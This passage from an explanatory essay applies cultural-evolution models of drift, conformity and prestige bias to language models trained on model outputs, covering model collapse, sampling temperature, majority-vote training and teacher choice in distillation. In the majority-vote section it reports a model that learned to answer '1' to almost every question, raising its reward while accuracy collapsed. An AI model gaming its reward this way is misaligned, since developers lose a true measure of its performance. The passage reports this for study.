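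The effective number of demonstrators explains most of this. A standard result in population genetics is that a population with two neutral variants tends to stay close to uniform if the mutation rate is below one divided by twice the effective number. For 100 equally popular demonstrators, the threshold is 0.5 percent. Unbiased copying would therefore also produce a dominant trait at a mutation rate of 0.05 percent, so that dominance is not evidence of prestige bias.

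The example runs used a bias strength of ξ = 0.4. With fixed prestige, this leaves 87 effective demonstrators and puts the threshold at about 0.6 percent, so a mutation rate of 1 percent is enough to keep both traits in circulation. With earned prestige, Nakata and colleagues estimate that only about ten agents still served as demonstrators. This raises the threshold to about 5 percent, so one trait can dominate at the same mutation rate.

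In the first version, the ninety ordinary agents still receive 78 percent of the copying at ξ = 0.4, so Nakata and colleagues' comparison of these ten to its ten prestigious agents is misleading. The first version has 87 effective demonstrators, compared with ten or fewer here. This difference strengthens Nakata and colleagues' conclusion that the unequal distribution of prestige matters more than whether prestige changes over time.

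The turnovers are abrupt because, when everyone copies the same leader, a random switch by that leader spreads to everyone one round later. At a mutation rate of 1 percent, the leader switches about once every hundred rounds. Nakata and colleagues see a parallel in social media trends, where a few influencers have huge audiences and the behaviour matters so little that people change it easily.

In the model, copying ended up concentrated on a single agent and stayed there, which is clearly unrealistic because real celebrities do lose their followings. The prestige values that Nakata and colleagues discuss add up to about 100, which implies that they counted only the picks from the latest round. If so, an agent whom nobody picks in one round has zero prestige, and nobody can ever pick it again. At ξ = 1 the process is the same as the potters' drift, with demonstrators in place of patterns,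 and one demonstrator must eventually receive all the copying. Nakata and colleagues suggest that learners could instead choose at random from a list of the most prestigious agents, which would spread the copying more widely.

### When prestige and merit come apart

The traits discussed so far have been equally good. In *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, Egozi and Ram (2023) modelled learners who choose their demonstrators one after another. The chance of picking a given demonstrator depends on that demonstrator's success, with weight α, and on how many earlier learners chose the same one, with weight 1 − α.

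The second part works like an urn of coloured balls in which every ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The first few draws are random, but they affect all the later ones. Egozi and Ram found that the response to success acts like natural selection, while the response to popularity acts like drift. The population behaves as though its size were αN + (1 − α) instead of N.

This makes it much harder for a better variant to spread. If one of 1,000 learners holds a new variant with a 4.4 percent advantage in success, Egozi and Ram's formula gives it an 8.4 percent chance of eventually taking over when learners look only at success. The chance falls to 0.9 percent if α is 0.1 and to 0.16 percent if α is 0.01, which is only slightly above the 0.1 percent chance of a variant with no advantage. The better variant still gains on average, but chance usually eliminates it while it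 is rare.

Prestige bias can also push a trait to a harmful extreme. Boyd and Richerson described such a runaway process in 1985, by analogy with the evolution of the peacock's tail. Suppose that apprentices admire potters who make large pots, because at first only a skilled potter can make one. By copying these potters, they learn both to make large pots and to admire them. In the next generation the average pot is larger, the standard for admiration is higher, and the most admired potters are those who exceed it. The preference and the trait continue to reinforce each other even when neither has much to do with skill any longer, and pots can grow until they are too heavy to lift.

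Bell (2013), in *Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models*, modelled copying among traders in a financial market. Some traders buy an asset when its price is below its underlying value and sell when it is above. The rest are speculators, who buy if they are optimists and sell if they are pessimists. If speculators copy each other at random, the proportion of optimists doesn't change. If they follow price trends, the price stays near the underlying value or cycles around it. But if they copy people whose assets seem to have gained most over their underlying value, universal optimism can sustain itself and keep the price above that value. The price can go higher when speculators do a larger share of the trading.

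Bell calls this prestige bias, but his speculators respond to apparent gains, so it is closer to success bias with a faulty measure of success. The copying itself produces the gains that attract more copying. The bubble forms only if enough speculators start out as optimists, because universal pessimism is also stable.

Nakata and colleagues point out that earlier models of harmful prestige assume that prestige has already stopped reflecting success, but don't explain how this happened.

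### When people look at copying counts

Brand and colleagues let prestige develop during an experiment and tested whether people used it to choose whom to copy. They recruited 269 people for an online quiz, in groups of up to ten. Each of the 100 questions had two possible answers, and participants could answer themselves or copy someone else in their group. No one learned whether an individual answer was right. A participant's prestige was the number of times others had copied them in the first 40 questions.

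In the remaining 60 questions, anyone who wanted to copy first chose between seeing copying counts and seeing one other kind of information. For some groups the alternative was scores, which they strongly preferred. Other groups had seen scores in the first round but now chose between copying counts and randomly generated player numbers, and they strongly preferred the counts. People who looked at the counts picked the most-copied person available about 98 percent of the time.

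The theory also predicts that people will ignore prestige that carries no information. To test this, Brand and colleagues showed some groups only random player numbers in the first round, so that the later copying counts had nothing to do with ability. They found no strong evidence that these groups preferred the counts to the player numbers, and concluded that people use prestige only when it is informative. But their estimate is very imprecise. Converted to a probability, the chance of choosing the counts is about 83 percent, with a plausible range from 45 to 97 percent, which is compatible with both indifference and a marked preference for uninformative counts.

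Prestige did not clearly improve scores either. Average scores were 69.7 percent in groups with informative prestige, 69.5 percent in groups that could see scores throughout and 66.9 percent in groups with neither, but the differences were too uncertain to count as an effect. People copied on only 9 to 15 percent of the second-round questions. The three best players in the experiment were all in groups that never saw scores, and others copied them two, three and five times.

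### Whether prestige carries over to other subjects

Henrich and Gil-White expected prestige to make famous people "influential even beyond their domain of expertise". They also thought prestige could be limited to one field. For example, a person with no interest in grass hockey feels no special deference towards an excellent player. *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) tested this with 397 people and the same kind of quiz, covering geography, art history, languages and the weights of objects.

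Participants strongly preferred to see how often each player had been copied on the topic in question rather than on all topics combined. They preferred the combined counts to counts from a single different topic, and preferred counts from a different topic to random player numbers. The last preference shows that prestige in one topic carries over somewhat to another, but the effect was weak. When participants could choose only between prestige from a different topic and a random number, they copied on 7 percent of questions, compared with 14 to 20 percent in the other groups.

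Preferring same-topic prestige was not always the best policy. Participants' overall scores in the first round predicted their later performance in geography and languages at least as well as their scores in those topics did, probably because the overall score was based on four times as many questions. The quiz labelled its topics clearly and gave everyone practice in all of them, but Brand and colleagues suspect that people who know little about a field are worse at telling its experts apart, and might, for example, defer to a biologist on physics.

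Studies of existing communities suggest that prestige often has sources other than knowledge. Brand and colleagues cite research among the Tsimane, an indigenous people in Bolivia, in which prestige was related to holding a formal position but not to knowledge of medicinal plants. Brand and Mesoudi likewise found that prestige in volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and kayaking clubs, was related to positions like captain or secretary but not to quiz scores. Yet when the groups had to nominate one member for a bonus round, they chose the best scorer rather than the most prestigious member, which suggests that people can give someone high status without taking that person's advice on everything.

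### How strongly people follow prestige

Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, measured how sharply people respond to differences in prestige. Their model calculates a demonstrator's weight by adding one to the demonstrator's prestige and raising the sum to a power called prestige sensitivity. When the sensitivity is below 1, each increase in prestige adds less weight than the last, and when it is above 1, each increase adds more. In simulations of 400 individuals where distance did not matter, influence became highly unequal once the sensitivity passed about 1.25. At 1.5 and above, the whole population deferred to a single leader.

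They then had 800 people in groups of ten judge whether a display of 80 dots contained more blue or yellow dots. In 40 of the 50 trials, participants gave their own answer and then had to choose a group member to copy. They could see how often others had copied each member, and how accurate each had been over the last one, three, five or ten trials. The estimated sensitivity was 2.76, so doubling the prestige term makes a demonstrator nearly seven times as attractive.

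Influence in the groups was very unequal, but prestige was not the only reason. Participants were even more sensitive to differences in accuracy than in prestige, so nearly all accuracy-based copying went to the most accurate member. Inequality was about as high in groups that relied mostly on accuracy as in groups that relied mostly on prestige. Copying can therefore become concentrated through success bias alone.

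The experiment also suggests how prestige can fail to track merit. Participants gave prestige 0.4 times the weight of accuracy when they could see accuracy over ten trials, but more than three times the weight when they could see only the latest trial. Morgan and colleagues consider this sensible, because prestige can pool many people's observations when each person has seen little. But prestige was least informative in the groups that saw only the latest trial. It barely tracked accuracy there, and the data are consistent with no relationship at all. The early copiers had almost no information to guide them, so the counts they produced were of little use to anyone else.

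### Visible popularity in a music market

The best-known experiment on visible popularity is the Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Visitors to a website could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some did not see other people's choices. The rest entered one of several "worlds", each with the same songs, and saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

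Visible counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less popular. They also made success harder to predict, because different songs became hits in different worlds. The effect was stronger when the website listed songs in order of popularity. Quality still had some effect. The songs that visitors liked best when they chose independently rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

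The Music Lab experiment doesn't test prestige bias, because its counts showed the popularity of songs, which are variants, and not of the people who chose them. It doesn't establish conformity either, since the urn with extra balls also produces unequal and unpredictable results, even though the chance of drawing a colour there is never more than proportional to its share. The experiment does allow a comparison that ordinary markets can't, because the same songs start from zero in several separate worlds. Someone who saw only one of those worlds couldn't have known how much its hits owed to luck.

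## Training on model outputs: drift, and when it becomes conformity

Luck also matters when language models learn from text that earlier models wrote. An assistant might open 60 percent of its replies with "Sure" and 40 percent with "Certainly". A developer might then train a second model on those replies, a third on the second model's replies, and so on. If "Certainly" has disappeared by the tenth model, drift may have removed it, or some step in the process may have favoured whichever word was more common. The amount of human text needed to prevent the loss depends on which of these happened.

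### Why retraining aims at unbiased copying

Training makes the texts in the training set more probable, but a model can't make every opening more probable at once, because the probabilities must add up to one. If 600 of 1,000 replies begin with "Sure" and 400 with "Certainly", the model fits them best by giving the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their shares in the data. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) proves more generally that standard training recovers the text's next-word probabilities if the model can represent them, and otherwise finds the closest approximation it can.

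*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a single training step. When a model that says "Sure" 60 percent of the time and "Certainly" 40 percent trains on a sample of its own output, each "Sure" raises the probability of "Sure" and each "Certainly" lowers it. Each "Certainly" has a larger effect, 0.6 compared with 0.4, but appears less often. The two effects cancel exactly, so the model stays the same on average, as it would under unbiased copying.

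### Drift in a line of models

The cancellation holds only on average, and each generation trains on a finite sample. Gilestro represented a model's knowledge as a list of items with probabilities. In each generation he drew n samples from the parent's list and set the child's probabilities to the frequencies in that sample. This is exactly the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model of drift in population genetics, which the apprentice potters also followed. After t generations the expected diversity is

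H_t = H_0 (1 − 1/n)^t

where H_0 is the diversity at the start. With 1,000 samples a generation, H takes 693 generations to halve. Gilestro's simulations matched the formula to within 0.5 percent.

At this rate of loss, drift is harmless for common words in models that train on trillions of words. Rare words can be lost sooner, because n counts only the samples that bear on the choice in question. Of a thousand books that all contain the word "the", perhaps only two mention a particular village festival. Riis gives the chance that a word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M words as (1 − p)^M. A word that occurs once in a million therefore has a 37 percent chance of being missing from a batch of a million words. A model that gives unseen words zero probability cannot produce the missing word again unless later data reintroduces it.

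A training loop without real data eventually produces only one outcome. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), an outcome's probability of being the one that remains equals its share at the start, as with the patterns on the pots.

Real networks don't copy frequencies perfectly, and Gilestro measured how they depart from the formula. Two networks that generate sequences smoothed the data, giving some probability to items they had never seen. They lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts, though some of the diversity they kept was spurious. A network that draws handwritten digits sharpened the data, concentrating on the most common kinds. It started with thirty kinds of digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses) and after fifteen generations drew only one. Gilestro could reproduce the smoothing by adding mutation to the drift model. Adding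 a temperature below 1 reproduced the sharpening, which means the digit network was a conformist copier without having been set up as one.

### Model collapse, and what later work changed

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), the best-known study of such loops, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects, in which the rare parts of the original content disappear. They called this effect model collapse. The paper became the standard warning about a web full of machine-generated text. According to Gilestro, though, the study found only minor degradation when each generation kept 10 percent of the original data.

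Later researchers asked what happens if developers keep the old data instead of replacing it with each new batch. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two main results for a simple model, a bell curve that each generation refits to n samples. If new samples replace the old ones, the curve's width eventually shrinks to zero. If the samples accumulate, the squared width settles, on average, at a fixed fraction of its original value, about 98 percent when n is 100. The early samples stay in the pool and each new batch makes up a smaller part of it, so later random changes become too small to matter.

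Increasing the batch size each generation has a similar effect, even without any old data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that the total error stays bounded if batch size grows faster than linearly with the number of generations. If the batch size doubles each generation, the average squared error in estimating a mean never exceeds twice the error from the original real data alone.

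Some of the fastest recorded collapses may not have been drift, in which models copy in proportion to frequency. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) note in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* that Shumailov and colleagues produced their language-model text with beam search, which follows several candidate texts and keeps the most probable one.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found another cause of lost diversity in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. If a user sets one random seed for a whole batch of prompts, vLLM uses the same random draws for every prompt. If the seed stays the same in the next generation, it repeats those draws. Training makes the words selected by the first draws more probable, and the next generation then selects words using the same draws. In one model, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98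 to 15 percent in three generations. When Liu and Han changed the seed every generation, the share ended at 95 percent, and with a separate seed for each prompt it stayed above 99 percent.

Each generation in that experiment trained on 2,100 texts, and drift with that many samples removes only about 0.1 percent of H in three generations. Drift doesn't explain a loss hundreds of times faster than that, but the cause need not be conformity, and in this case it was a single line in a script.

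### Temperature as a conformity exponent

Most users don't want a model's raw probabilities. They lower the sampling temperature T, which makes the model choose its likeliest words more often and its unlikely ones less often. The setting changes the probability p_i of each token to

p_i' = p_i^(1/T) / Σp_j^(1/T)

This is the exponent form of conformist transmission, with a = 1/T. The same equation describes a language model sampled at a temperature below 1 and the restaurant guests who favoured fuller restaurants more than proportionally. At T = 0.8 the exponent is 1.25, which happens to be one of the values that fit the papal names.

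A single round of sampling at T = 0.8 barely changes the assistant's openings, from 60/40 to 62/38. But the next model learns the sharpened shares, and sampling from it at 0.8 sharpens them again. Each round multiplies the log odds by 1.25, so "Sure" rises to 65.3, 68.8, 72.9 and 77.5 percent over the next four generations, and to 97.8 percent by generation ten. This calculation assumes unlimited samples, so none of the change is drift. With 1,000 samples a generation, drift alone would take about 2,400 generations to remove as much diversity.

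Drayson and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on this. They fine-tuned two small models on Wikipedia passages and had them write new second halves for the same passages. They then trained the next generation only on those continuations, and went through this cycle of writing and training nine times. They repeated the whole process with different ways of choosing words. Their diversity score measures how rarely a text repeats short sequences of words, and human text scores 89.

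| How the model chose words | GPT-2, first and last generation | SmolLM2, first and last generation |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to probability (T = 1) | 95 → 100 | 91 → 92 |
| T = 0.9 | 88 → 25 | 83 → 24 |
| Only from the 50 likeliest words | 85 → 70 | 83 → 57 |
| Only from the likeliest words that together make up 95% | 92 → 87 | 87 → 47 |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.9, which corresponds to an exponent of only 1.11, reduced both models' diversity by about 70 percent, while sampling at T = 1 did not reduce it. The conformity model predicts the direction of this effect, but the size is harder to compare because the diversity score measures repetition within texts instead of the shares of competing variants.

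However, diverse text wasn't always good text. At T = 1, GPT-2's later text was varied but hardly resembled human writing, and the final model predicted real text worse than any other model in the table. Errors accumulated there too, but they spread the output out instead of narrowing it. SmolLM2 kept its variety and most of its quality.

In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) use the same equation to describe repeated sampling below T = 1. They point out that earlier work on accumulating data used T = 1, which people almost never use in practice. In their experiment, a small language model kept all its earlier data and added new samples each generation. Its error on unseen books grew about 90 times faster at T = 0.7 than at T = 1, where it hardly grew at all. Accumulation thus seems to work well against drift but badly against conformity.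 The experiment compared only a few temperatures, so it supports the direction of the effect but doesn't confirm the exact exponent.

Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens and samples from the rest in proportion to their probabilities. A cut-off of 95 percent leaves a 60/40 split unchanged but turns 96/4 into 100/0. Copying is therefore unbiased until one variant reaches 95 percent, when the setting removes the other. Sumit and colleagues found that in their model the likeliest token already had at least 95 percent of the probability at 73 percent of steps, so the cut-off would remove every other token at those steps. After five rounds of self-training, this was true of 90 percent of steps.

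### When a more certain model is not a conformist one

Sumit and colleagues had a model answer 3,000 trivia questions and then trained it on its answers, for five rounds. They kept T at 1 and used the 95 percent cut-off. Entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about its next token, fell by 60 percent in four rounds, while accuracy on a separate test hardly changed (57.3 percent at the start and 56.7 percent at the end). Most of the fall came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from the cut-off. When they trained on each answer once and removed the cut-off, entropy stayed flat, though they ran that version only once.

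Training a model twice on the same answer makes it more likely to repeat that answer, but it doesn't obviously favour majorities. Suppose a model is trained until it always gives whichever answer it sampled. A question that it used to answer 60/40 then becomes 100/0 in 60 percent of cases and 0/100 in the other 40 percent. The model's answer to each question no longer varies, but the average share of the initial majority answer is still 60 percent. This is drift with a sample of one. To detect conformity, a researcher would have to check whether answers that start in the lead win more often than their starting share, which falling entropy can't show.

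### Sharpening words is not the same as sharpening answers

The identity a = 1/T is exact for a single token, but most answers contain many tokens. Suppose a model starts its answer with word A 60 percent of the time and with word B 40 percent of the time. After A, it chooses among three endings with equal probability, and after B, it always ends the same way. The most common complete answer starts with B and appears 40 percent of the time, while each of the three answers starting with A appears 20 percent of the time. A model that always takes the most likely next token starts with A, so it never gives the most common answer.

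A temperature of 0.8 has the same but weaker effect. Conformity about whole answers, with an exponent of 1.25, would raise the B answer's share from 40 to 44 percent. Sampling each token at T = 0.8 instead lowers it to 38 percent, because this process is conformist about first words and the three A answers together are more common than B. If each model trains on the previous one's output, B falls to about 2 percent after ten generations, even though it began as the most popular answer, and the three A answers share the rest equally.

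*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature and sharpening the distribution over whole texts differ in general. Low temperature favours tokens with many unlikely continuations, while sharpening whole texts favours tokens with a few likely ones. Lowering the temperature can therefore shift probability from an answer with a fixed wording to one that many people phrase in slightly different ways.

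Sharpening also acts separately on each prompt. If the assistant says "Sure" in every casual conversation and "Certainly" in every formal one, the overall split may be 60/40, but lowering the temperature changes nothing because the word never varies within either setting. The equation for temperature describes conformity only where the same prompt can produce different answers, and it applies most cleanly to choices made in a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

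### Majority votes as training labels

Developers often have a model answer the same question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. With two possible answers and three attempts, this is the three-demonstrator model with D = 1. An answer the model gives 60 percent of the time becomes the label 64.8 percent of the time, and a new model that learns from such labels is a conformist copier of the old one. Unlike temperature, the vote acts on complete answers, so it avoids the problem with first words. It can also be much stronger. With 64 attempts, and ties broken at random, the same answer becomes the label about 95 percent of the time.

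Some developers go further and use the majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model answers a question many times, and training raises the probability of the answers that agree with the majority. No human or program checks whether the majority is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can reinforce errors. If the most common answer is wrong, the reward makes it more common and more likely to win the next vote, while correct answers get no reward. Wrong majorities are much more frequent on hard questions.

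*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models the process as a race between the leading answers and notes that the race's outcome stays random even when each training step is small. This fits conformist transmission near an even split, where a chance lead decides which variant wins.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained on its own majority answers to AIME25, a set of hard competition problems. Nearly all of those answers were wrong from the start. As training continued, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer rose towards one, and accuracy fell to zero. In a separate experiment, more attempts per question made the labels more stable, but a larger vote only identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is right.

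The most extreme case goes beyond what the conformity model predicts. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a model trained with majority votes came to answer "1" to almost every question. Its reward rose for almost all of training, while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, which is about how often 1 is the right answer.

If the model had conformed on each question separately, it would mostly have kept the answer it favoured at the start, and many of those answers were right. But the same weights produce the answers to all the questions, so training on some questions also changes its answers to others. If the model gives the same answer to every question, its answers always agree and earn the reward. When the developers stopped the reward from acting directly on the tokens of the final answer, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained with correct labels.

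Training on majority votes doesn't always end this badly. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that such training can improve a model at first and damage it later. One safeguard it describes is to monitor whether correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervene before wrong answers dominate.

### Filters that favour quality

Developers filter much synthetic data before training on it. A developer might keep only programs that pass their tests, or only replies that a scoring model rates highly. These filters also reduce variety, but they are content or success biases, which don't depend on how common an item is.

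Filtering can therefore make a rare variant common, which conformity never does. Suppose that one program in a hundred uses an unusual method that always passes the tests, while the usual method passes half the time. Filtering raises the unusual method's share from 1 to 2 percent. Sampling at T = 0.8 instead would lower it to 0.3 percent, and a majority vote of three would lower it to 0.03 percent.

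Filtering synthetic data can still make it uniform. Qiao and colleagues imagine a hospital that can't share its records and so keeps the synthetic records that most resemble its own patients. Each round removes more records of the kinds of patients the hospital rarely sees. They prove that if every generation keeps only the samples nearest a fixed target, variety eventually shrinks to zero, even when old data accumulates. Accumulation does slow the loss considerably.

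In Riis's model, agents look several words ahead as they write. If their text only has to match existing patterns to be published, they gradually erase any structure longer than their memory. The longer structure survives if publication instead requires a quality that short-range imitation can't produce.

Filtering answers by the model's confidence resembles conformist copying. A model's confidence in an answer is roughly how often it would give that answer, so the filter favors common answers. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the half of the answers in which the model had most confidence, the model became overconfident faster than when it trained on a random half. This was a single run, but the result is in the expected direction.

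### Real data against drift

Real data, meaning here text that people wrote, restores variants that a line of models has lost. Gilestro worked out how much of it a line of models needs when the only problem is drift. If each generation adds r real samples to a much larger number n of inherited ones, diversity settles at about

2r/(2r + 1)

of the diversity in the real data. One can see why by picking two items and tracing each back through the items it was copied from. In any generation, the two lines meet in the same item with a probability of about 1/n, and one of them reaches a real sample with a probability of about 2r/n. Real data therefore comes first with probability 2r/(2r + 1). If the lines meet first, the two items are identical copies. If a real sample comes first, the two items go back to independent draws from the real data, so they differ as often as any two real items do.

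The amount of diversity a model keeps depends on the number of real samples it trains on each generation, not on their share of the training data. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95 percent, whether the model also trains on two hundred inherited items or two million.

Ten samples are not enough to preserve any particular rare item, though. An item that makes up one in ten thousand real samples needs about ten thousand of them in every generation to have a 63 percent chance of appearing. The samples also have to cover the right subject. When Gilestro used a fixed amount of real data on one topic out of ten, about half of that topic's rare items survived, but when he spread the same amount over all ten topics, only 7 percent did. The digit network, which tends to sharpen, needed about twice the share of real data estimated from the drift model.

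### Real data against conformity

Conformity is a systematic error that recurs in every generation, and a fixed number of real samples can't counteract it once the inherited data greatly outnumbers them. Theory for image generators supports this. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) found that if a share α of each training set is fresh real data, the effect of an error made m generations ago is multiplied by (1 − α)^(2m). With 10 percent real data, 12 percent of the effect remains after ten generations, and with 50 percent practically none does. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), the same researchers show that a generator trained this way moves away from the real data even if it learns perfectly, because the usual way of producing images leaves a little noise in each one. How far it moves depends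 on the noise and the share of real data.

The conformity model gives an exact threshold for a simple case. The following is a calculation from that model, not a measured result. Suppose that two variants are equally common in the real data, that a share g of each training set is real, and that the rest comes from the previous model at temperature T. With unlimited samples, a variant with share p in one training set has the following share in the next:

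p' = g/2 + (1 − g) p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Now give one variant a very small lead over an even split. Sampling multiplies the lead by 1/T, and mixing in real data multiplies it by 1 − g. The lead fades if (1 − g)/T is less than 1, which means that

g > 1 − T

At T = 0.8, real data must therefore make up more than 20 percent of every training set. With less than that, an even split can't last, and one variant pulls ahead until the two forces balance. With 10 percent real data, this happens at about 88/12. The same calculation works for other temperatures and for labels chosen by a majority of three:

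| How the synthetic data is made | Real share needed for a stable even split | Final split with 10% real data |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.8 | 20% | 88/12 |
| T = 0.7 | 30% | 93/7 |
| Majority of three answers | 33% | 94/6 |
| T = 0.5 | 50% | 95/5 |

If humans wrote 1 percent of a trillion-word training set, their ten billion words are more than enough to stop drift between two common variants. But if the rest comes from a line of models sampled at T = 0.8, the two variants still end up at a split of about 99 to 1.

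Even a share of real data above the threshold doesn't fully restore the original proportions. If the real data is split 60/40 and makes up 30 percent of each training set, the split at T = 0.8 settles at about 70/30. The leading variant can't take over, but it remains more common than it is among people.

A proper test of the threshold would vary both the temperature and the real share, which none of the experiments above did. When Sumit and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the model's answers with reference answers written for the questions, entropy rose over four rounds instead of falling. But they sampled at T = 1, and the reference answers probably differed in style from the model's own, so entropy may have risen because the model learned a new style, not because it recovered lost variants.

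The calculation also helps to explain why accumulating data failed at low temperatures in Benati and colleagues' experiments. As the pool grows, the original data becomes a smaller share of it, and a small lead grows in proportion to the pool's size raised to the power 1/T − 1. One experiment, at T = 0.7, began with 20,000 real symbols and added 5,000 synthetic ones in each of 5,000 generations. By this formula, a small lead would grow about 21-fold over the whole experiment. If each batch replaced the last, the same growth would take only nine generations. Accumulation therefore greatly slows conformity but doesn't stop it. Consistent with this, the network moved slowly over the 5,000 generations towards a fixed pattern in which each symbol always leads to the same next one.

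As a remedy, Benati and colleagues add some anticonformity by also training the model on samples that it draws at a temperature above 1, which makes rare variants more common. In the experiment with symbols, this stopped the slow movement towards a fixed pattern, although the network ended up somewhat more random than the original data. In GPT-2, which they sampled at T = 0.8, the remedy only slowed the decline. After fifteen generations, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, was about 980 with the remedy and 1,960 without it.

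## Distillation from leading models: how far it resembles prestige bias

In those experiments, each model learned from its predecessor. Developers also train new models on the output of stronger ones from other companies. In the first half of 2025, for instance, many research groups taught small models to solve math problems by training them on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose long chains of reasoning are visible to users. This looks a lot like the village example, in which half the apprentices copy the potter whose pots never crack.

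Whether distillation from a leading model is prestige bias depends on why the developers chose that teacher, since the student model has no part in the choice. It is the student, though, that acquires any irrelevant habits the teacher passes on.

### How developers choose a teacher

A developer can try several teachers and keep the one whose student models do best. This is success bias, because the developer chooses by observed results. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had three candidate teachers answer the same kinds of questions, then fine-tuned the same small model on 31,600 examples from each. With mathematics questions, the students of Alibaba's QwQ-32B averaged 44.2 percent on tests of mathematics, code and science, compared with 41.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1's students and 30.6 percent for those of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Yet DeepSeek-R1 itself is better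 than QwQ-32B at solving many problems, and leads it by 23 points on one science benchmark.

According to *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026), many developers use the strongest available model as the teacher and treat its test performance as a sign of how good its training data will be. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) calls this the "straightforward" approach. A benchmark rank then works as a first-order prestige cue, much like a surgeon's job title. It is a borderline case because a benchmark does measure results, but it measures how well a model solves problems, and the developer needs a model that teaches well. A laboratory's name would be a clearer example of a prestige cue. Developers may well rely on names, but they have little reason to say so in a technical report.

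Second-order cues come from what other developers do. Before comparing teachers, Guha and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher in all their experiments because this was "standard practice for many reasoning datasets". They say such habits persist because generating data with several teachers and training a student on each is too expensive for many researchers, who fall back on heuristics. Henrich and Gil-White expected people to rely on prestige when they cannot easily compare potential teachers themselves.

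But DeepSeek-R1 may also have become the standard teacher because it was easy to use. Guha and colleagues note that training small models on reasoning became possible only when users could see the reasoning of models such as Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. A developer who needs visible reasoning has few models to choose from, whatever their reputations. Developers can also inherit a teacher by reusing existing data, perhaps without thinking about the choice. For example, an earlier OpenThoughts dataset took 600,000 examples from OpenR1-Math, a public collection.

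Developers choose some teachers for reasons unrelated to success or prestige. DeepSeek trained several small models on the output of its own DeepSeek-R1 and released them alongside it. NVIDIA likewise built its own specialised teachers for the large model described earlier. A company already has access to its own model and doesn't need a competitor's permission to use it. Developers may also prefer a teacher from the same family as the student, because earlier research found that this can make distillation more effective.

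Success bias may become more common as teachers become easier to test. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) sampled 200 solutions from each of six candidate teachers and scored how well the solutions suited a particular student. The two teachers with the best scores produced students almost as good as those of the teacher that turned out to be best. The study left out teachers that did well with every student, so it doesn't show how often matching teachers to students would change a developer's choice.

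### How few teachers there are

Suppose one teacher writes 80 percent of a developer's synthetic data and five others write 4 percent each. The sum of squared shares is 0.8² + 5 × 0.04² = 0.648, and its inverse, the effective number of demonstrators, is about 1.5. The five minor teachers therefore add very little variety to the data. If the leading teacher wrote half and the others a tenth each, the effective number would be about 3.3.

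Copying one leader makes models more alike, but it doesn't necessarily make any one of them more repetitive. Unlike the potters in the example, who each paint one pattern, a language model can give many different answers to the same question. A teacher that opens 60 percent of its replies with "Sure" and 40 percent with "Certainly" can pass on both words in those proportions, even if it is the only teacher.

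The same effective number of teachers can also describe two quite different industries. In one, every developer uses the same mixture, with 80 percent from the leading model and 4 percent from each of five others, so the students are all alike but each learns from six teachers. In the other, each developer uses only one teacher, and 80 percent of developers choose the leader while 4 percent choose each of the other five. Some students then differ from the rest, and two chosen at random have the same teacher 65 percent of the time.

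In the first industry, sharpening can increase the leader's influence. If each teacher has its own opening word and always uses it, a student sampled at T = 0.8 will use the leader's word 89 percent of the time instead of 80.

Testing teachers carefully doesn't ensure variety either. After their comparison, Guha and colleagues used QwQ-32B to write all the answers in a dataset of 1.2 million examples, so the effective number of teachers was one. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* explores an alternative. For each prompt, a program called a router picks a teacher from a larger pool, which has 15 candidates for mathematics. This method also selects teachers by their results, but it can keep several in use if they are good at different things.

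Nobody seems to have published each teacher's share of synthetic data across the industry, so the effective number of teachers for AI as a whole is unknown. Some evidence suggests it is small. Gilestro notes that the public repository Hugging Face held more than three million models by 2026, most of them fine-tuned, distilled or merged from a few foundation models. The same teachers also recur in research. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* includes DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller gpt-oss model among its six candidate teachers. But researchers may choose well-known teachers to make their results easy to compare, so their choices are weak evidence about commercial practice.

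Counting teachers can also overstate how independent they are. If six teachers contribute equally but four of them learned a habit from the same older model, the effective number of sources for that habit is two.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

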